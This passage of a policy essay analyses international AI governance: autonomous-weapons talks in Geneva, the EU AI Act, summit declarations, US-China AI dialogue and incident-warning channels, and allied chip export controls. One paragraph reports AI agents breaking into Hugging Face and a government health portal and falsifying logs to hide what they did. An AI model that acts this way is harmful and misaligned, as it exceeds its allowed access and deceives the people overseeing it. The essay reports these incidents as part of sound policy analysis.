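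The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva the following month. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, which cited Reuters. The gap between 163 and about 100 probably exists because some UN members do not belong to the CCW and because a government can vote to negotiate "an instrument" without wanting a binding one.

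Supporters of a binding text argue that people must remain responsible for killing and that an army cannot respect the laws of war if it cannot predict what its weapon will do. The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

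Opponents have mostly argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. American delegates said in earlier rounds that autonomy could make weapons more accurate and spare civilians, and they preferred a non-binding code. Israel has also stressed possible humanitarian benefits, and Russia has called new rules premature. Military advantage explains the refusal to negotiate more easily than these arguments do. A weapon that recognises a hospital and aborts its attack might be better than a frightened soldier, but the proposal would have restricted many weapons without banning them, so that possibility is a reason to draft the rules carefully rather than to refuse to negotiate.

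The compromise, reached early on 21 November, gives the experts two years to draft an instrument by consensus. They will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. This is a small step beyond the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. The two-year deadline applies to the draft, and no state has promised to adopt a treaty by then.

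Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that the Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, saw the outcome as a significant step forward, while campaigners saw it as the lowest common denominator. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how members were carrying out the existing convention.

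CCW members have agreed on a ban before, in 1995, when they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used them widely. Consensus became possible because the US Defense Department, the most important sceptic, had turned against such lasers only weeks earlier. Supporters of some other bans gave up on consensus and moved negotiations outside the CCW, as Canada and others did with landmines in 1996 and Norway did with cluster munitions a decade later. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could now do the same, but probably without the United States, Russia and Israel.

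### What changed after governments signed

A signature shows what a government is willing to support publicly. A new domestic law is stronger evidence of commitment, because officials and companies may have to obey it. Neither establishes that the state itself behaved differently, or that the agreement caused any change.

States have signed the Council of Europe convention, but it is not known to have changed any state's conduct. The EU, the only member to ratify it, already had its own law. The AI Act entered into force a month before the EU signed the convention, and a document on EU Monitor describes the Act as the main law through which the EU will implement it. When the EU signed, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, celebrated that the Act "goes global", Eunews reported. The European Parliament later consented to the convention by 455 votes to 101, according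 to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention was an easy promise for the EU, in the sense Downs and colleagues described, because the EU had already decided to do most of what it requires.

The Bletchley summit has the best claim to have influenced what states did. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes that week. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada later set up similar bodies, and the institutes formed an international network. Governments hired staff and began testing models. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, since published in several editions. But Britain had started the taskforce that became its institute months before the summit, and the American institute grew out of the Biden administration's own plans. The summit may have mattered more to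 the governments that set up institutes later. None of these governments is known to have stopped a company from training or releasing a model because of the summit's declaration.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and most did. This is evidence that a summit can influence developers, although the largest developers already had such plans. A published plan also does not show that a company held back a model it would otherwise have released.

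The military texts have had even less visible effect. The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and updated it in January 2023, a month before the United States launched the Political Declaration, so the declaration drew on American practice more than it changed it. Smaller countries may have usefully copied the American procedures, but no state is publicly known to have abandoned or redesigned a weapon because it endorsed this declaration or a REAIM text. The CCW talks have not visibly slowed the spread of autonomy in weapons either, and Khaama Press reports concerns about its use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

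Silence is weak evidence, however, especially about armed forces, which rarely announce the weapons they decide not to build. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a declaration has a 50 per cent chance of changing some state's conduct. Suppose also that outsiders would notice such a change within two years only 40 per cent of the time. If they notice nothing, the probability that the declaration worked falls to

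(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375.

On these invented numbers, an observer who sees no effects should become more doubtful but not certain. Seeing no effects should be stronger evidence against agreements whose effects would be public, such as new laws, than against those that might change a procedure inside a defence ministry.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most powerful set of AI rules that several countries share. Its bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August. Developers must notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and must assess and reduce those models' risks. PauseAI would forbid training at that level. Fines for banned practices can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. But the Act is also the hardest of the shared rules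 to learn from, because the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, and most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, do not apply yet.

An EU regulation becomes law in every member country without a national vote, so governments cannot sign it and then put off ratification. They can still be slow to carry it out. Each had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, and many missed the deadline.

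A dispute in Hungary shows how hard it is to trace a government's conduct to the Act. In March 2025, weeks after the Act's first bans took effect, the Hungarian parliament outlawed the Budapest Pride march and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition. Legal experts and members of the European Parliament argued that this broke the Act's limits on live facial recognition in public places. That depended partly on whether the police would identify people during the march or afterwards from recordings, which the Act restricts less. The march went ahead in June with a huge crowd, and the police later said they would not punish participants. The Act may have made officials more careful, but prosecuting so many people would have been difficult anyway.

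The EU can also punish governments. In 2024 its highest court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each day of delay, for disobeying an earlier ruling on asylum seekers. When Hungary did not pay, the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. Hungary still did not promptly change its asylum rules, so even a large and certain penalty may not sway a government that cares enough about the issue. No global AI agreement gives anyone comparable power over a state, since few states receive regular payments from the body that would penalise them.

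The negotiations over the Act provide some evidence that law can bind reluctant governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general AI models and wanted companies to regulate themselves. France wanted to protect the developer Mistral, and Germany wanted to protect Aleph Alpha. The three governments eventually accepted a weaker version of the rules, which now applies to them. Realists would note that they secured concessions first, but they did not get the voluntary system they had asked for, partly because they could not block the Act by themselves and valued the rest of the bargain.

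If European companies comply, treaty advocates would credit the fines, and constructivists would credit decades of common institutions and a partly shared identity. Realists would point to the EU's market of about 450 million people, which foreign companies do not want to lose. Those who combine treaties and norms would note that European governments had accepted non-binding principles, including the OECD's, before they wrote the law.

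Britain left the EU in 2020 and still shares much of its history and many of its values, but it has no general AI law and tried to attract developers with lighter rules. This suggests that a common European outlook would not have produced the EU's AI Act without EU institutions. It is only weak evidence, because Britain left partly over sovereignty and may have been less inclined to accept common rules from the start. A better test would be whether France enforced the Act against Mistral, a French company, as firmly as against an American one.

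### Four readings of the record

Outside the EU, no AI agreement combines legal duties with inspections and penalties. Advocates of binding treaties can fairly say that their remedy is untested and that they would have predicted the declarations' weak effects. But the Council of Europe convention imposes only mild obligations and still received just one ratification in two years. A treaty that limited training would impose much stricter ones. If governments will not ratify mild obligations, advocates need to show that governments would ratify strict ones, as well as that these would work once in force.

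The best evidence for relying on norms may be what governments say when nobody makes them agree. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. The researchers expected division but found that these bodies were arriving at similar priorities, such as accountability and data protection, by different methods. For example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on human officials with final authority to make AI decisions open to challenge, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov argues that this convergence will last longer than a negotiated deal because it comes from shared problems and does not depend on diplomats getting along.

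This convergence is encouraging for everyday uses of AI, but the documents record what officials wrote, not what governments did. The bodies also aren't independent of one another, since many have the same members. Turbov's own example, the OECD principles, which the G20 endorsed and national strategies cite, looks more like imitation than bodies reaching the same principles separately. Convergence is weakest where rival states would have to restrain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a successful military norm to gain followers, but REAIM's latest text had fewer supporters than its first. The principles had become more detailed, so the fall may partly reflect the greater demands of signing rather than weaker belief in the norm. The 163 votes on autonomous weapons are better evidence of a norm, but the states best able to build the weapons are among those resisting a binding rule.

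Realists find this pattern easy to explain. Powerful countries sign general statements, leave their armed forces out of binding texts and resist restrictions on weapons they expect to need. Events outside the negotiations also support the realist view. In June 2026 the United States cut off all foreign countries, including allies, from Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). EU leaders then put "AI sovereignty" on the agenda of their November summit in Dublin, as a realist would expect of states that had just learned how dependent they were.

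Realism is less helpful in explaining why American policy changed. The United States supported the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but opposed a similar one in 2025, and it endorsed two REAIM texts before declining the third. In that time, the views of the people in office changed far more than the balance of power did. Domestic politics explains these reversals better, so the next administration could change course again.

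The view that treaties and norms need each other fits the Bletchley institutes as well as the AI Act, because officials who test models together may develop the shared standards a later treaty would need. But the missed Seoul thresholds and the shrinking support for REAIM show that repeated meetings do not reliably produce stronger commitments. The experts in Geneva will provide a clearer case by 2028. If they agree on a detailed text that the United States and Russia will accept only as a declaration, supporters will have to decide whether to take it as a first step or negotiate a treaty without those two countries.

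## Whether the United States and China share enough for norms to work

The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly over AI, outside the summits and the Geneva talks. Since 2024 their leaders have made each other several promises, none backed by inspections or penalties. The promises will hold only if both governments want to keep them or think they should, so they are a good test of how well norms work between rivals.

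### The promises and their wording

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first of these promises in Lima in November 2024. Both governments wrote in their accounts of the meeting that the leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders signed no joint text, but a commitment that both governments publish in matching words just qualifies as soft law. It also required little change from either country. The United States had made the same promise in 2022 with Britain and France, and China had shown no sign of wanting a machine to launch its missiles. Neither government explained what counts as human control, so it is unclear whether an officer with four minutes to confirm a computer's warning would have it.

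The next agreement grew out of trade talks. Chinese and American officials had met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then stopped. They resumed in September 2026 during a round of trade consultations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

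The two governments describe this agreement in similar terms but under different names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry announced a China-US AI Dialogue. Mint reported that the ministry, when asked about the new term, said it "respects the US side's wording". Its spokesman was still saying "artificial intelligence" two days later.

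Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the names probably don't change what the dialogue covers. But the White House claimed an agreement that China did not confirm, and without a signed text to consult, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The same could happen with a more important disagreement.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Either side could also promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *U.S. officials, experts urge continued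 efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), published by China's state news agency, reported his point about shared risks but left out the testing, the human judgement and the warning.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent reported the understanding on military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks included it, according to the US government broadcaster VOA.

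Bessent's wording leaves it unclear which military decisions would require human involvement. The Straits Times reported that he said, in the same sentence, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose and killed one soldier on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Negotiators would have had to choose between them.

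On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin published a declaration, but none of its four points concerns AI. They cover nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). Russia may not have wanted a point on military AI, or Trump and Xi may have thought a private understanding was enough. Chinese officials also may not think Xi promised what Bessent described.

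| | American account | Chinese account | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Soft law, in matching accounts of a meeting |
| **September 2026: dialogue** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | Soft law, in separate accounts |
| **September 2026: channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Soft law, in separate accounts |
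| **November 2026** | A human involved in military decisions, or at least in major ones | AI always under human control, with no mention of armed forces | Spoken understanding, reported by one side |

Since 2024, the promises have become broader and less firmly written down, and the two governments have been slow to carry them out. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced separate talks between officials in November, or to have said by the end of that month that the channel was open. Two days before the leaders met, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

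### Why rivals would warn each other

Recent accidents give both governments a reason to want the channel. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not under attack if agents like these got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure.

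Suppose that an American AI agent disrupts a Chinese power grid, and that Chinese officials think there is a 40 per cent chance of a deliberate attack. Suppose they also believe that the United States would send a prompt notice after 80 per cent of accidents, and that an attacker would send a false one 30 per cent of the time. If a notice arrives, the probability of an attack falls to

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.2.

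If no notice arrives, it rises to

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.7.

On these invented numbers, Chinese officials can learn from the notice without trusting the United States. They only need to think that an honest sender is more likely to use the channel than a dishonest one. American officials have a selfish reason to report an embarrassing accident, because silence would make it look like an attack. The notice would be more convincing if it included details that an attacker would want to keep secret, such as which accounts the agent had used and how to shut it down.

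The calculation also shows how a badly run channel could do harm. If only 40 per cent of American accidents led to a notice, because companies reported late or nobody was on duty, a notice would lower the probability of an attack only to about 33 per cent. The harm would be greater if Chinese officials still believed the channel was reliable, since they would treat silence after an accident as evidence of an attack.

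### What the channel still lacks

A government has to know about an AI accident before it can warn others. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would both first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents.

Existing rules only partly meet this need. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but they usually have 15 days, or 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger, and the reports go to a state emergency office. Since November 2025, China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. That is fast enough for a hotline, but the rule concerns damage to networks and data, so it might not cover an AI system that evaded its operators without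 causing such damage.

The two governments also have to agree on which incidents justify a warning. Triolo expects the channel to cover an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A case like the Australian data breach would qualify under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold would produce many warnings about minor faults, and officials might learn to ignore the warnings. A high threshold could delay the warning until the damage was done and the other side had begun to suspect an attack.

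The channel needs people at both ends who understand the technology and can reach those with authority to act. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants the leaders of both countries to be told quickly about incidents involving nuclear command systems. Regular testing also matters. American and Soviet operators sent test messages over their hotline every hour so they would know promptly if it failed.

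Even a well-staffed channel is of little use if one side refuses to answer. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach any Chinese official in authority. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, agreed to restore it in November 2023, and then made only limited use of it. Military officials from both countries held the first meeting of a new crisis communication group on 2 and 3 November 2026, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

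American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety measure that should be most reliable when relations are worst. Chinese officials have more often treated contact as something to withhold when the other side misbehaves. They have also worried that hotlines make the United States more willing to take risks near China's coast. So the two governments may both want to avoid accidental war without sharing the norm that a hotline depends on, which is that contact continues during a dispute.

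The AI channel came out of trade talks and Bessent leads it for the United States, so China might not cut it off in a military dispute. A trade dispute would put it at greater risk.

### Great powers as managers

In Bull's idea of great-power management, great powers keep order together, though he did not think they did so automatically. In *The Great Irresponsibles?* (1980), he complained that the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped behaving like managers. Governments that want to limit AI might hope that today's two leading powers, the United States and China, will take on this role. Whether they meet Bull's standard depends on what they regard as a common interest, what they contest, and whether each accepts the other's position.

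The United States and China have a real but narrow common interest in AI. Both want people to make the decisions about nuclear war, and both want to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Bessent has suggested planning together for uncontrollable agents and for non-state groups with cyber or biological weapons. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had agreed to use the dialogue to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". These dangers would come from accidents or other people's conduct, so neither government has to give up a weapon or a model to oppose them.

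On battlefield weapons, the two governments agree mainly on keeping their options open. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every strike. In a 2022 paper for the talks in Geneva, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that are lethal and indiscriminate, operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be switched off, and evolve beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a norm against it would not restrict most autonomous drones.

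Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders on either side could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure. A human would still be involved, as Bessent requires, but might do little more than approve the recommendations.

Neither government is willing to slow down. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". After the Washington summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In August 2025 China's State Council set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Xi's call to keep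 AI under human control doesn't change those targets.

Some people in the United States oppose this. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A future American government might therefore want more from China than Trump does. It would still have to persuade Chinese leaders that a pause was not a way to preserve the American lead.

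American chip controls make that suspicion reasonable. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent defends the controls as a way to preserve American leadership. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative condemned technological monopolies and coercive limits on supply. Each side therefore describes the other's policy as a threat to safe AI.

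The United States and China also disagree about who should write the rules for everyone else. China wants the UN to have a central role in what its foreign ministry spokesman called "a fairer and more equitable global AI governance system". This position carries little risk for China, since the UN's existing AI bodies cannot restrain it, and it appeals to poorer countries that resent American dominance. But it suggests that China does not want to govern AI jointly with the United States. The American administration rejects a strong UN role and prefers to deal directly with China.

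### Equals in some things

Xi has repeatedly asked the United States to treat China as an equal. In Shenzhen he spoke of the right way for the two to get along "as two major countries", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that he told Trump and Putin at their meeting that major powers should respect each other's political systems and talk before acting on sensitive issues. Trump often responds in similar terms. He spoke of the three countries' "special responsibility" to work together, according to The American Conservative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin End Summit With ‘Joint Declaration of Peace’*, using the phrase the American and Soviet governments applied to themselves in 1985. The three governments published versions of their declaration that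 differed mainly in the order of names, a common way for diplomats to avoid ranking countries.

The United States does not accept China as an equal in AI. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Chan argues that Trump can approve talks on AI because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, a leap by Chinese developers could make the American government less willing to talk when talks mattered most. But the government might also take limits more seriously if it were no longer sure of winning.

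Chinese leaders have no reason to accept second place either. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A cap on training at today's levels could freeze China's disadvantage in chips, while a cap that let it catch up would require the United States to give up a lead that Americans value. The Washington Naval Treaty had a similar problem when Japanese officers came to see its ratio as a mark of inferior rank, but the navies could at least count battleships. Nobody has a comparable measure of AI power, so it would be hard to agree on what equality meant.

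Other states also have to accept what the managers do. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, saw the Shenzhen declaration as a pushback against international norms and courts. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026) argues in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that nearly every commitment in the declaration protects the signatories from accountability, boosts fuel supplies or repeats an old promise. The declaration did not mention AI, but a private understanding between the same leaders is unlikely to reassure countries that have spent twelve years asking for written limits on autonomous weapons.

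So far the United States and China have cooperated more on managing crises than on AI itself, which is still useful. Much of the early cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union was also crisis management, beginning with the hotline of 1963, and limits on long-range missiles came nine years later. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for more. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations allow, and Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Neither forecast is certain, since a serious accident could quickly change what both governments want.

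Constructivists might find some encouragement in how often the leaders meet. By November 2026 they had held three summits that year and were planning a fourth for December in Miami. Repeated contact can build trust, but much of this contact depends on two men. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A norm should survive the people who first agreed to it, so this is close to the opposite of one. Trump has two years left in office. Two presidents also reached the 2015 understanding on commercial hacking, and it was in trouble by the second year after one of them left.

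### What allies do without a treaty

If shared identity makes norms stronger, the best evidence should come from American allies, and the Netherlands and Japan seem to provide it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. These rules would have achieved much less alone, because the Dutch company ASML and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron also make essential machines. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished arrangement. Japan then restricted exports of 23 types of equipment from July, and the Netherlands restricted ASML's more advanced machines from September.

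Each government passed rules under its own law, with no treaty, joint inspectorate or agreed penalty. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing group that coordinates export controls on military and dual-use goods, could hardly have coordinated these rules, because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. The three governments trusted one another enough to rely on a private understanding instead.

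A common identity helps explain this. The Netherlands and Japan are both democracies and military allies of the United States, and their officials have worked with American officials for decades. The Dutch government said it wanted to keep its technology out of undesirable military uses, avoid strategic dependence and preserve its technological lead. Those were American aims too, and Dutch ministers may well have believed in them.

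But the Netherlands and Japan already had this identity in 2021, when they applied no such controls, so it cannot alone explain why they acted in 2023. American pressure grew between those years. The first Trump administration had already lobbied the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and the Dutch withheld the export licence in 2019. The United States also claims authority over many foreign products that contain American technology. ASML's machines use light sources made in California, so Dutch officials knew that Washington could restrict sales without their consent.

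The American government used that power in October 2023, when it extended its own controls to some older ASML machines that Dutch rules still allowed. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024. Three months later the United States widened its controls on foreign-made equipment again, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had comparable rules. Trump's Action Plan made the threat explicit, recommending that the United States use its export rules and secondary tariffs against allies that sold China what American companies could not.

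South Korea is also a democracy and an American military ally, but it did not join the 2023 arrangement. Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China, and the United States gave them waivers to keep supplying those factories with equipment. Shared identity was evidently not enough when joining would have cost South Korea a great deal. The comparison is imperfect, because South Korea makes less of the equipment that matters most and the United States may have pressed it less.

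The controls also cost the Netherlands less at first than one might think. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, as Chinese factories bought older models and took delivery before the restrictions tightened. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the early cooperation was shallower than the diplomacy around it suggests.

Pressure explains the timing and extent of the controls better than identity does, but identity probably affected how the allies responded. The Dutch and Japanese governments bargained over details, then changed their own laws and did not retaliate. They could give way without fearing that the United States would use its stronger position to attack them, and they may have disliked the pressure but shared its purpose.

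China has retaliated against similar pressure by using its control of rare earths and other critical minerals in the trade dispute. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. Chinese leaders see the chip controls as an attempt to keep their country weak, so giving way would make them less secure as well as poorer. The methods that worked on the Netherlands are therefore unlikely to make China accept limits on AI, and continuing to use them may give Chinese officials another reason to doubt American promises.
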